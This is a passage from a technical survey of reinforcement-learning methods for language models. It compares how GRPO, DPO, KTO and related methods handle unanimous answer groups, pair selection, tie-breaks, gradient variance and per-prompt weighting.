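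The sign advantage also changes the updates from mixed groups, so it is a poor test of the effect of unanimous groups alone. If one of four answers is correct, GRPO's advantages sum to zero, while the sign advantage gives +1 to the correct answer and −1 to each of the other three. Nie and colleagues did not run a version that used +1 and −1 only in mixed groups.

In *CAST*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) leave the starting advantages in mixed groups unchanged, but give every answer a fixed base advantage of +1 in an all-correct group and −1 in an all-wrong one. They trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps with 8 answers per problem and tested it on five sets of competition-style mathematics. Accuracy averaged 44.9% with the fixed advantages and 40.3% without them, with everything else unchanged.

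That is the cleanest comparison available, but the gain depends on another part of the method. CAST adjusts the advantage of each token with a "self-teacher", a frozen copy of the model that the trainer refreshes every ten steps. The adjustment uses the gap

$$g_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the answer and both probabilities depend on the prompt and the preceding text. In a correct answer, a token with a negative gap gets a negative advantage. In an incorrect answer, a token with a positive gap gets a positive one.

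Together, these rules make the sign of a token's advantage follow the gap rather than the verifier. In a unanimous group at the default settings, the size of the advantage is also the same for both verdicts, between 1 and 1.05 for a positive gap and between 1 and 1.2 for a negative one. An all-correct and an all-wrong group differ only at tokens where the gap is exactly zero, as it should be everywhere just after a refresh. Most of the 4.6-point gain may therefore come from pulling the model towards a recent version of itself on more text, rather than from knowing whether the answers were right.

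When Li and colleagues turned off the sign changes but kept the fixed advantages, average accuracy fell to 34.7%. In an earlier version of the method, which had no sign changes, fixed advantages raised the average only from 31.4% to 32.4%. Differences of that size are hard to tell from chance, since the untrained model's score on one of the five sets varied by almost 4 points between evaluation seeds.

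The comparison with GRPO is even harder to interpret. GRPO had hardly begun to learn under this training budget, averaging 31.9% compared with the untrained model's 30.8%. CAST's answers were also nearly twice as long, at about 9,800 tokens compared with 5,300. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, CAST scored 41.3% and GRPO 21.0% with a limit of 32,000 tokens, but with a limit of 2,000, CAST scored 15.4% and GRPO 15.6%.

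### Weighting tokens by entropy

A constant advantage treats every token in an answer alike. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, propose RL-ZVP, which varies the advantage in unanimous groups with the entropy $H_t$, a measure of how uncertain the model was about the next token:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} \alpha H_t & \text{if all answers are correct} \\ -\alpha\,(\max_k H_k - H_t) & \text{if all answers are incorrect} \end{cases}$$

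The maximum is over the tokens of the same answer, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. Suppose an answer has three tokens with entropies of 0, 0.5 and 2. Their advantages are 0, $0.5\alpha$ and $2\alpha$ if the whole group is correct, and $-2\alpha$, $-1.5\alpha$ and 0 if the whole group is wrong. The method rewards the most uncertain tokens most and penalises them least, because Le and colleagues expect the reasoning to branch there. Mixed groups keep their usual GRPO advantages.

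*EP-GRPO* (2026) gives some support for treating these tokens as important. It randomly replaced the 5% most uncertain tokens in a trained model's answers, and accuracy fell more than 3.5 times as far as when it replaced the 5% least uncertain ones. But entropy doesn't show whether a token helped, because it depends on the text written so far and not on which token the model picks next. For a prompt that the model always solves, the updates from the different possible tokens therefore still cancel on average, apart from effects of answer length. Entropy can concentrate the signal from a group that was unanimous by chance, but it can't create a signal for a prompt whose answers always get the same result.

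Le and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. They also ran GRPO with DAPO's resampling and allowed it as many gradient steps as RL-ZVP.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with resampling | RL-ZVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.1% | 32.9% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.9% | 49.6% | 55.1% |

Resampling needed 2.45 times as many generated answers as the other two methods on the small model and 5.29 times as many on the large one. RL-ZVP's lead over GRPO is more persuasive than CAST's because RL-ZVP and GRPO both learned a good deal. RL-ZVP also needed no more generated answers than GRPO, and generating answers took about half the time of each training step. However, the terms for all-correct and all-wrong groups were switched on together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them produced the lead.

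Having more usable prompts may not help much in itself. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a model trained on about 600 problems performed comparably to one trained on about 17,000. If this holds more widely, some of RL-ZVP's benefit may come from changing how the model explores rather than from the additional problems.

### Losses that take single answers

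Fine-tuning on correct answers doesn't require pairs and is equivalent to using an advantage of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In the four-prompt example, it would train on 14 answers, 8 of them from prompt D. If the current model generates the answers, the expected update for each prompt is again in the direction of $\nabla p$, which may be why RAFT++ performed so similarly to GRPO in Xiong and colleagues' tests.

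Nie and colleagues tried adding a small fine-tuning loss on stored answers to other methods. With the sign advantage, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 67.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. With a weaker rule called TASA (threshold-anchored signed advantage), it rose from 45.9% to 49.8%. TASA gives each answer in a unanimous group an advantage of only $\pm 1/G$. In a mixed group, it gives each correct answer $1/k$ and each incorrect one $-1/(G-k)$. These mixed-group advantages produce the same update direction as all-pairs DPO when every pair has the same sigmoid factor, so TASA is close to all-pairs DPO with a weak signal from unanimous groups added.

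Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is the best-known relative of DPO that drops the pairs. Each answer needs only a label, desirable or undesirable, which a verifier can supply directly. KTO keeps DPO's comparison with a reference model but applies it to one answer at a time. With $h = \log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}} = \lambda_D\,[1-\sigma(\beta(h - z_0))], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{incorrect}} = \lambda_U\,[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - h))]$$

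Here $z_0$ estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference. It replaces the second answer as the point of comparison, and the trainer treats it as a constant when computing gradients. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can compensate for unequal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Training would use all 32 answers in the four-prompt example, 14 as desirable and 18 as undesirable.

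KTO's gradient is closely related to the sign advantage. KTO multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-probability by $\pm\lambda\beta\,\sigma(1-\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid at the same argument as in the loss. When the policy equals the reference, $h$ and $z_0$ are both 0 and $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is 1/4. With $\beta = 0.1$ and both weights set to 1, the factor is +0.025 for every correct answer and −0.025 for every incorrect one. Online KTO that refreshes its reference at every step is therefore the sign advantage multiplied by a constant, so the conflicting results for the sign advantage also apply to it. It should do well where the model can already solve most of its problems and add noise where it can't.

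With a fixed reference, KTO's factor shrinks once an answer's probability has moved far in *either* direction, whereas DPO's stays large for a badly ordered pair. If $z_0$ is still near 0 and the log-probability of each token in a 400-token incorrect answer falls by 0.1, $\beta h$ reaches −4 and the factor drops to about 7% of its starting value. The shrinking factor limits how long an offline run keeps pushing down the same eight failed answers to prompt A, but it doesn't determine which answers gain the probability they lose.

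### Finding the missing answer elsewhere

DPO's loss also allows one response in a pair to come from outside the group, so a DPO trainer can still build pairs for unanimous groups. For prompt A, where every sample is incorrect, the preferred response could be a reference solution, as in the GSM8K experiments of Pang and colleagues. For prompt D, where every sample is correct, the rejected response could be an incorrect answer from an earlier version of the model.

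A textbook solution and a model's failed attempt also differ in wording, layout and length, and the model can increase $\Delta$ by learning any of these differences instead of correctness. Making old incorrect answers less probable hardly changes the model's behaviour if it has stopped writing them.

Nie and colleagues tested pairs from earlier rounds by adding a DPO-like loss to TASA. They stored correct and incorrect answers to each prompt and weighted each pair by the prompt's estimated success rate and the age of the pair's answers. If they counted age in training steps, the age weight of a pair from the start of the 200-step run would have fallen to 37% of its initial value by the end. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 45.9% to 50.8% over seven runs, more than the variation between runs would explain. But the stored pairs could also come from mixed groups, so the gain can't be attributed to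 unanimous groups alone. The method still produces no pairs for prompts that the model never solves.

For those prompts, the correct answer has to come from somewhere else, such as a stronger model. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a 27-billion-parameter teacher to train smaller models on questions about images. Training the smallest student (0.8 billion parameters) to imitate the teacher raised its average score on image benchmarks from 41.0% to 41.5%, but lowered its average on text benchmarks from 25.2% to 22.5%. Training the student on answers it didn't write can't fully explain the drop, because imitating the teacher's probabilities on the student's own answers also lowered the text score, to 23.2%.

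ZPPO instead puts the teacher's answer into the prompt. When fewer than half of the student's attempts are correct, the student generates a new group of answers from a prompt containing one correct answer from the teacher and one incorrect answer of its own, without labels showing which is which. A second kind of prompt lists the student's incorrect answers and labels them as wrong. The student still generates every answer that enters the loss, and the new group may well contain both correct and incorrect answers.

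ZPPO raised the smallest student's image average to 50.3%, while GRPO using the same system for repeating hard questions reached 45.5%. Lee and colleagues also tracked questions that a student with 2 billion parameters initially never answered correctly and that came up again at least once. The student later reached a success rate of at least one half, without any help in the prompt, on 28% of these questions with ZPPO and 4% with GRPO. DPO could also use groups with no correct answers, as long as both answers in a pair respond to the same extended prompt.

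*Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature according to a prompt's history and uses no outside answers. This can turn a unanimous group into a mixed one, and it reportedly improved accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks. It works only when the model has some chance of producing a different result.

### The risk to variety

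Repeated training on solved prompts could make a model's outputs more uniform. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* traces the collapse of entropy during training mainly to tokens with positive advantages, and under the sign advantage, every token in an all-correct group has a positive advantage. RAFT++ also loses variety quickly, which is consistent with this effect.

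The chance of finding at least one correct answer in many attempts, which should fall if this narrowing is severe, rose in all three of the main experiments here. Nie and colleagues measured a 99.4% success rate within 100 attempts for the sign advantage, against 99.0% for their baseline and 97.2% for the untrained model, although scores so close to the maximum could hide a problem. RL-ZVP improved on GRPO's success rate within eight attempts by 4.6 points on the small model and 4.0 on the large one. In CAST, adding the fixed advantages raised the average success rate within 16 attempts from 65.5% to 72.9%.

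A model could lose alternative correct solutions without any change in these numbers. These methods also all penalise incorrect answers, which may offset the effect of rewarding solved prompts, so the objection is strongest against training on correct answers alone. The case for including solved prompts is not strong either, since removing only the all-correct groups had little effect on training reward in Xiong and colleagues' experiments.

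### Comparisons with DPO and GRPO

Replacing DPO with KTO changes both the loss and the training data. In the four-prompt example, KTO uses all 32 answers, while standard DPO uses 4 and GRPO uses 16. If KTO outperformed DPO, the reason might be the answers to A and D, which GRPO doesn't use either. The improvement would therefore not measure what converting to pairs had lost relative to GRPO.

Running KTO once on every group and once on only the mixed groups would separate the two effects. The mixed-only run could be compared with all-pairs DPO and GRPO, because all three would learn from the same 16 answers. A GRPO variant with fixed or entropy-based advantages needs the same control before its score can represent GRPO in a comparison.

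## Choosing which answers to pair in a mixed group

DPO and GRPO can both learn from mixed groups, so these are the groups where converting to pairs can lose answers that GRPO would have used. Someone training with DPO has to choose which of the possible pairs to use. Prompt B, with 2 correct answers out of 8, has 12 possible pairs, and prompt C, with 4 correct out of 8, has 16.

### Best-versus-worst when the scores tie

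A common rule, best-versus-worst, makes the highest-scoring answer in the group the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. The rule selects a single pair when a reward model gives every answer a different score. With scores of 0 and 1, both correct answers to B tie for best and all six incorrect answers tie for worst. All 12 pairs satisfy the rule, so the choice of pair depends on how ties are broken.

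Lanchantin and colleagues use a different rule for each kind of score. For chat prompts, where a reward model scores the answers, they pair the best with the worst because they consider this simple and stable. For mathematics, they draw random pairs.

A program that applies best-versus-worst to verifier scores will produce pairs without warning even when answers tie. Python's `max` and `min` return the first of several equal items, so they pair the first correct answer with the first incorrect one. If the program instead sorts the answers from highest to lowest and takes the two ends, tied answers stay in their original order, so it pairs the first correct answer with the last incorrect one. This does no harm if the list follows sampling order, because the samples are independent and the first is no different from the others on average. But if the program adds answers as they finish, short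 answers will tend to come first. The `max` and `min` version would then select short answers on both sides, while the sorting version would pair short correct answers with long incorrect ones.

### Preferences that come from the tie-break

The DPO loss falls when the model learns any feature that separates chosen answers from rejected ones. Suppose the four correct answers to C are 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens long, and so are the four incorrect ones. The verifier's scores don't depend on length, and GRPO gives all four correct answers the same advantage. If the trainer pairs correct and incorrect answers at random, the chosen and rejected answers are equally long on average. But if it always pairs the shortest correct answer with the longest incorrect one, the chosen answer is 200 tokens long and the rejected one is 500. The model can then lower the loss by writing shorter answers, even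 if they become no more accurate.

Using the same tie-break on both sides doesn't fully solve this. Suppose correct and incorrect answers both have lengths spread evenly between 200 and 500 tokens. The shortest of $n$ answers then has an expected length of $200 + 300/(n+1)$. For B, that is 300 tokens for the shortest of the two correct answers and about 243 for the shortest of the six incorrect ones. The chosen answer would therefore be about 57 tokens longer than the rejected one on average, even though both are the shortest of their group and length is unrelated to correctness. For a prompt with 6 correct answers out of 8, the chosen answer would be about 57 tokens shorter on average.

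Picking the most probable correct answer can also introduce a preference for shorter answers. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so at an average of −0.3 per token, a 200-token answer has a total of −60 and a 400-token answer −120. Unless the trainer divides by length, the most probable answer will often be the shortest. This tie-break also favours solutions the model already tends to write, which may reduce the variety of its outputs.

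A second scorer, such as a reward model, could rank the correct answers by quality. This is most attractive when a model can easily be right by chance. In *Q-Reflector*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain whether an action in a phone app had worked and then give a yes-or-no verdict. They note that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. A random choice among the correct answers could therefore pick one with faulty reasoning.

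However, a second scorer can add its own biases. Lanchantin and colleagues found that answers generally grew longer during training in their chat runs, and they attribute this to the reward model's bias towards length. The same reward model could make mathematical solutions longer without making more of them correct.

Hosseini and colleagues tried something close to a second scorer on MBPP, a set of basic Python programming problems. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem, used their trained ranking model to keep the top 8 correct ones, and added incorrect ones up to a total of 16. After three rounds, they saw no substantial gain over skipping this step. They also fine-tuned the model that writes the answers on the selected solutions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect on pairing.

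Random selection adds no preference of its own, but it preserves any existing link between length and correctness. Lanchantin and colleagues found that shorter answers were more likely to be correct early in online DPO training. In that case, the chosen answers in random pairs are shorter on average than the rejected ones, and GRPO's advantages reflect the same link. When they kept the reference model fixed, answers could collapse to very short ones and the validation reward fell. In stable runs, answers gradually grew longer. A tie-break that favours short correct answers would strengthen the tendency towards short answers, which can already damage training.

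A length preference may also remain in the finished model if no later stage of training corrects it. For example, *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Japanese language models whose training ended with DPO and included no reinforcement learning.

### Lost answers and ignored labels

Keeping only one random pair per prompt discards the other $G-2$ answers and the value of $k$. Changing the loss later can't recover this information because it is no longer in the saved data.

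All-pairs keeps every label in a mixed group. B's 12 pairs contain 2 different chosen answers and 6 different rejected ones, so anyone can recover $k$ by counting, provided that no two answers are identical. But the loss may still ignore it. Lanchantin and colleagues call their averaged loss GroupDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GroupDPO}} = \frac{1}{k(G-k)} \sum_{i\,\text{correct}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{incorrect}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x, y_i, y_j)$$

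Write $g_i$ for the gradient of an answer's log-probability, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x)$. When the policy equals the reference, every pair has a sigmoid factor of 1/2 and the update direction is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\,\text{correct}} g_i \;-\; \frac{1}{G-k}\sum_{j\,\text{incorrect}} g_j\right]$$

This is the average gradient of the correct answers minus the average gradient of the incorrect ones. Its coefficient is $\beta/2$ for both B and C, so the averaged loss gives a prompt the same weight whether the model solved it twice or four times. Summing the pair losses instead would make each prompt's weight depend on $k$.

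If a trainer kept all the scored answers, including those the loss ignored, trying another loss later only requires rerunning the training. A trainer who saved only one pair per prompt has lost the other answers and has to sample again. Saving the single number $k$ with each random pair would avoid part of this problem.

Within a single mixed group, all-pairs DPO loses nothing that GRPO uses. When the policy equals the reference, the two methods' updates point in the direction given by the bracket and differ only in size. With a fixed reference, DPO can also give different weights to answers that have the same advantage in GRPO. Suppose $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is +1 for one of B's correct answers, −1 for the other and 0 for all six incorrect ones. The sigmoid factors are 0.27 for pairs with the first correct answer and 0.73 for pairs with the second, so the second gets 2.7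 times as much weight. GRPO gives both an advantage of +1.73.

### The noise in one pair

If the trainer draws one pair uniformly from all $k(G-k)$ possibilities, the expected gradient equals the GroupDPO gradient, whatever the sigmoid factors are. Using one random pair therefore makes each update noisier but doesn't change the gradient on average.

Let $V_+$ be the variance of the log-probability gradient among correct answers to a prompt, added up over all the model's weights, and let $V_-$ be the same for incorrect answers. Assume that the answers are independent and that all pairs have the same sigmoid factor, and leave out the shared factor of $(\beta/2)^2$. A random pair is the difference between one correct and one incorrect gradient, while all-pairs is the difference between two averages:

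$$\text{random pair: } V_+ + V_- \qquad\qquad \text{all-pairs: } \frac{V_+}{k} + \frac{V_-}{G-k}$$

With 8 answers and both variances equal to $V$, the results are:

| Correct answers | Possible pairs | Variance, random pair | Variance, all-pairs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 7 | $2V$ | $1.14V$ | 43% |
| 2 of 8 | 12 | $2V$ | $0.67V$ | 67% |
| 4 of 8 | 16 | $2V$ | $0.50V$ | 75% |

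At $k = 4$, all-pairs has a variance of $V_+/4 + V_-/4$, a quarter of the random pair's, so the typical error is half as large. At $k = 1$, the variance is $V_+ + V_-/7$. Averaging reduces only the noise from the incorrect answers, because all seven pairs share the same chosen answer. If that answer contains an odd phrase or reached the right result by luck, every pair is affected. Counting the pairs as seven separate pieces of evidence would greatly overstate the evidence in the group.

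The two variances can differ. A longer answer's gradient sums over more tokens, so it usually varies more. If the incorrect answers are longer, as they tended to be early in the runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, $V_-$ may be larger than $V_+$. With $V_- = 3V_+$, all-pairs cuts the variance by 64% at $k = 1$ but by only 21% at $k = 7$, where all seven pairs share one noisy incorrect answer.

A trainer can often get most of the benefit with far fewer pairs. For C, matching each correct answer with a different incorrect one gives four pairs. If the sigmoid factors are equal, these pairs have the same average gradient as all 16, because each answer still has the same weight.

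The ten pairs per problem that Pang and colleagues used come close to this ideal. Suppose 6 of their 30 samples are correct, not counting the human-written solution. Matching the lists of correct and incorrect answers in order uses four correct answers twice, the other two once, and ten incorrect answers once each. If both kinds of answer have variance $V$, the total is $0.28V$, compared with $0.21V$ for all 144 pairs and $2V$ for one random pair.

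### Whether the extra answers are worth processing

All-pairs makes the training step take more compute, because the model has to process eight answers instead of two. The trainer can compute each answer's log-probability once and reuse it across C's 16 pairs, so the model doesn't have to process 32. At $k = 4$, four times the processing reduces the noise to a quarter. At $k = 1$, with equal variances, the noise falls by less than half.

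The trainer could also do the same amount of work with one random pair from each of four prompts. If all four were like C, this would reduce the noise from sampling answers by as much and cover more problems, but it would require 32 generated answers instead of 8. The case for all-pairs is therefore strongest when generating answers takes up most of the time.

As a rough example, generation took about half of each step in the runs of Le and colleagues. If the time for the rest of the step were proportional to the number of answers trained on, cutting that number to a quarter would shorten the step by about 38%, so a trainer using random pairs could fit 1.6 times as many steps into the same time. All-pairs divides the variance by 4 on balanced groups ($k = 4$) and by 1.75 on groups with a single correct answer ($k = 1$), so it would be clearly better in the first case and only slightly better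 in the second. Even that small advantage might disappear, because the extra steps also bring in new prompts.

The noise probably matters more in offline training. Online DPO draws a new pair each time it returns to a prompt, so the peculiarities of any one pair tend to average out. An offline set with one pair per prompt repeats that pair in every pass, which gives the model more chances to learn its peculiarities. A simple improvement is to store the whole scored group and draw a new pair from it in each pass, which still requires processing only two answers per prompt in each pass.

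### The GroupDPO experiment

Before GroupDPO, Hosseini and colleagues trained a ranking model on pairs drawn from all combinations of correct and incorrect solutions to each problem. They sampled 48 solutions per problem over three rounds, so a problem with 24 correct solutions would offer 576 pairs. Drawing from all combinations suits a ranking model, which has to place any correct answer above any incorrect one.

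Lanchantin and colleagues tested the idea on the model that writes the answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GroupDPO and compared it with semi-online DPO on one random pair per prompt. Performance did not differ substantially between the two methods.

This result is plausible because the two losses have the same expected gradient. Training with a batch size of 64 for many steps, with newly sampled answers, also averages out the noise already. Using more answers to the same prompt doesn't reduce the variation between prompts.

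The experiment doesn't rule out that the discarded answers sometimes matter. Lanchantin and colleagues used only one starting model, and for this experiment they report validation reward and entropy curves but no final test accuracies. They also didn't try GroupDPO offline, where repeating a single pair should do the most harm.

They also added a GRPO loss to GroupDPO, with a weight of 0.01 or 0.001, and again found no substantial difference. The added loss was unlikely to teach the model anything new, because both losses push a mixed group in nearly the same direction when the policy is close to the reference. For prompt C, their GRPO formula multiplies the difference between the average correct and incorrect gradients by 2, so a weight of 0.01 adds 0.02 to GroupDPO's coefficient of 0.05. This is similar to raising the learning rate by 40% on that prompt, or by 4% with a weight of 0.001.

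Their GRPO runs also suggest that extra answers to the same prompt soon stop helping. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 55.7% with groups of 4, 58.1% with groups of 8 and 57.6% with groups of 12, with standard errors of about 1.3 points. Part of the rise from 4 to 8 may come from having fewer unanimous groups.

### Pair selection with learned scores

The choice of pair has a much clearer effect when the scores come from a learned model. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 answers to each chat prompt and scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM. They took seven answers from each group: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score $\mu$ and to one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ above and below it. This gave 21 kinds of pair. They trained four Llama and Mistral models on each kind, 84 runs in all, and evaluated them on AlpacaEval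 2, a set of 805 questions. Their main measure was the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the tendency of longer answers to win comparisons.

Pairing the answer near $\mu+2\sigma$ with the one near $\mu-2\sigma$ usually gave the best results. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points above best-versus-worst, while pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu+\sigma$ gave 34.6%. Best-versus-worst did not reliably improve as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, and got worse for some models. It had the lowest training loss of the six pair types that Xiao and colleagues plotted, which led them to suspect overfitting.

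They then proposed a simpler rule: choose the best of all the samples and reject the worst of five random ones. Performance improved with more samples, up to a point. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, but for normally distributed scores it lies only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean on average. Avoiding the very worst answers may therefore matter more than rejecting one at exactly $\mu-2\sigma$.

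These 21 types can't guide the choice of pairs from verifier scores, because nearly all the distinctions between them disappear. In prompt B's group, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The maximum and the answers closest to $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$ are correct, while the answers at the other four points are incorrect. Twelve of the 21 types therefore pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, and these twelve types are indistinguishable by verifier score. The other nine pair two answers with the same score, so they aren't valid pairs.

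The results still suggest that when a reward model is used to break ties, always rejecting the lowest-rated incorrect answer could be a mistake, especially in a large group. But Xiao and colleagues measured success in chat, so the effect on mathematical accuracy is unknown.

Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) prove in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* that, for a fixed pool of answers and a fixed way of building pairs from ranks, the scoring rule affects DPO only through the pairs it selects. Two rules that select the same pairs give the same loss and gradient, however much their scores differ.

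They also ran a matched experiment in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model designed engines that had to be feasible and have the right mass. A learned critic scored each design separately for feasibility and mass. Each run used 4,000 pairs and the same starting model, critic, pool of designs and training recipe. The runs differed only in how they combined the two scores. One method, the "hard gate", treats feasibility as a pass-or-fail condition instead of adding it to the mass score.

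| Rule for ranking designs | Pairs shared with the hard gate | Designs that met both requirements after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of both scores | 10% | 13.4% |
| Feasibility score × 0.005, plus mass score | 21% | 25.8% |
| Feasibility score × 0.1, plus mass score | 15% | 31.2% |
| Hard gate | 100% | 31.1% |

Under the plain sum, the chosen designs were feasible far more often than the rejected ones but hardly closer to the right mass. With a weight of 0.005, the chosen designs were much closer to the right mass but feasible only slightly more often. That weight had been the best for picking a single design from a set of candidates, so a rule that is good at finding the best answer can still produce poor training pairs. The two most successful rules produced large differences in both properties, although they shared only 15% of their pairs.

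A follow-up on programs for processing heart recordings was less encouraging. Cieślak and Łubiński chose the feasibility weight by a method they had fixed in advance, and the results were not equivalent to the hard gate's with any of the three models they tested. With Phi, at least 97% of the usable outputs became the same generic program, while the hard-gate runs still produced dozens of different programs.

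Tie-breaks between verifier scores should usually matter less than this. If the verifier is accurate, every valid pair has a correct chosen answer and an incorrect rejected one under any tie-break. The sum rule in the engine experiment, however, could choose designs with the wrong mass. On GSM8K, where the sum and the hard gate gave pairs with nearly the same information about success, the trained models reached 64.7% and 64.2%. The collapse with Phi is still a reason to check the variety of a model's outputs as well as their accuracy when trying a new tie-break.

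### Caps and filters

Trainers often use more than one of the possible pairs per prompt, but not all of them. Guo and colleagues sampled five answers to each input and removed any that were cut off by the length limit, had the wrong format, or were duplicates. Of the incorrect answers that remained, they kept at most the first two generated and paired each with a correct one. The 880 inputs gave 559 pairs. Since each input could give at most two pairs, between 280 and 559 inputs (32% to 64%) gave at least one.

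Without the cap, a mixed group of five answers would give four or six pairs. The cap reduces this to one or two, which limits how much of the data can come from one input. It also removes some information about $k$. If all five answers pass the filters, a single pair means that exactly one was incorrect, but two pairs could come from a group with two, three or four incorrect answers. When only one answer is correct, both pairs have to use it, so the second pair adds less information than the first.

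A cap can also apply to the whole dataset, as with the 4,000 pairs in each engine run. This keeps the amount of training equal across the selection rules being compared. But if there are more valid pairs than the cap allows, the trainer also has to decide which prompts to keep.

Filters change what the model can learn from the pairs. Guo and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO before DPO, and their GRPO reward included a bonus of 0.1 for the right format. In the DPO stage, both answers in every pair had the right format, so the pairs did not directly train the model to prefer it. Filtering out cut-off answers similarly removes examples that could teach the model to finish in time, but it also keeps the model from learning to write less just because many rejected answers hit the length limit.

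A typical GRPO run gives a cut-off answer a score of 0 and makes it less probable. If only the DPO run filters out these answers, the GRPO model gets extra training in finishing within the length limit. That skill alone can change the results considerably, as it probably did in Nie and colleagues' GSM8K runs. A fair comparison would remove cut-off answers for both methods or for neither.

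## How much each prompt counts in the update

On a mixed group, DPO and GRPO can update the model in the same direction but by different amounts. The averaged DPO loss gives prompts B (2 of 8 correct) and C (4 of 8 correct) the same weight, while GRPO gives C slightly more. This weight depends only on $k$ and $G$, so a trainer who knows both numbers can calculate how the conversion to pairs changes it and correct for the difference.

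### The weight of a GRPO group

Let $\bar g_+$ be the average log-probability gradient of a group's $k$ correct answers and $\bar g_-$ that of its $G-k$ incorrect ones. GRPO multiplies each answer's gradient by its advantage and averages over the group. The correct answers each have an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, so together they contribute

$$\frac{k}{G}\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}\;\bar g_+ = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\;\bar g_+$$

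The incorrect answers each have an advantage of $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$, and the same calculation gives $\bar g_-$ the same coefficient with a minus sign. The whole update is therefore

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, g_i = s\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-), \qquad s = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity, because $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. (Lanchantin and colleagues use $s$ for the number of updates between weight copies, which is unrelated.) Subtracting the mean alone gives a coefficient of $s^2$, and dividing by $s$ reduces it to $s$.

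Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") leaves out the division, so its weight remains $s^2$. The GRPO formula of Lanchantin and colleagues has the same weight. The baseline that Nie and colleagues label DrGRPO includes the division, so its weight is $s$.

The length of the update depends on both its coefficient, $s$, and the distance between $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$, which varies between prompts. Bay and Yearick incorrectly describe $s$ alone as the length.

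### DPO's weight at the first step

The comparison with DPO below follows from writing the two gradients side by side and is not a published result. It assumes that both methods treat answer length the same way.

At the first step, when the policy equals the reference, the averaged all-pairs loss gives an update of $\frac{\beta}{2}(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-)$, and one random pair gives the same update on average. This update has the same direction as GRPO's, but its coefficient doesn't depend on $k$. If the trainer sums the losses of all $k(G-k)$ pairs, the coefficient becomes $\frac{\beta}{2}k(G-k)$. This equals $s^2$ times the constant $\beta G^2/2$, so summed all-pairs DPO gives prompts the same relative weights as Dr. GRPO.

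| Method | Weight | 1 of 8 correct | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair or averaged pairs | constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $s$ | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Dr. GRPO, or DPO with summed pairs | $s^2$ | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because multiplying the whole row by a constant is equivalent to changing the learning rate. In GRPO, a group with 4 correct answers out of 8 counts 1.5 times as much as a group with 1 correct answer. In Dr. GRPO, it counts 2.3 times as much. The weights are symmetric, so a group with 7 correct answers counts the same as a group with 1.

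Dr. GRPO's match with summed pairs is no coincidence. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that GRPO without the division is a U-statistic, which here means an average over all pairs of answers in the group. Each pair contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(g_i - g_j)(r_i - r_j)$$

In Dr. GRPO, a pair of answers with the same score contributes zero but still counts in the average. A pair is valid for DPO if one answer is correct and the other is incorrect. A group of 8 answers has 28 pairs, of which 7 are valid when one answer is correct, 12 when two are and 16 when four are. Dr. GRPO effectively divides the valid pairs' total by 28 every time, while averaged DPO divides it by 7, 12 or 16. The conversion to preference pairs loses the prompt weight because it drops the tied pairs.

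Other rules for building a dataset also weight prompts, intentionally or not. Drawing pairs uniformly from a pool of all valid pairs gives each prompt a share proportional to $k(G-k)$, as in Dr. GRPO. Pang and colleagues took ten pairs from every prompt, which weights all prompts equally. With Guo and colleagues' cap of two pairs, and no answers filtered out, a prompt solved four times out of five counts half as much as one solved once out of five, whereas GRPO would weight the two equally.

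If the trainer has saved $k$ with each pair, multiplying the pair's loss by $s$ restores GRPO's weights. The first-step update becomes $\frac{\beta}{2}s(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-)$, which is GRPO's update times a constant. The multiplier is 0.43 for B's pair and 0.50 for C's. Multiplying by $s^2$ instead gives Dr. GRPO's weights.

### What each method maximizes

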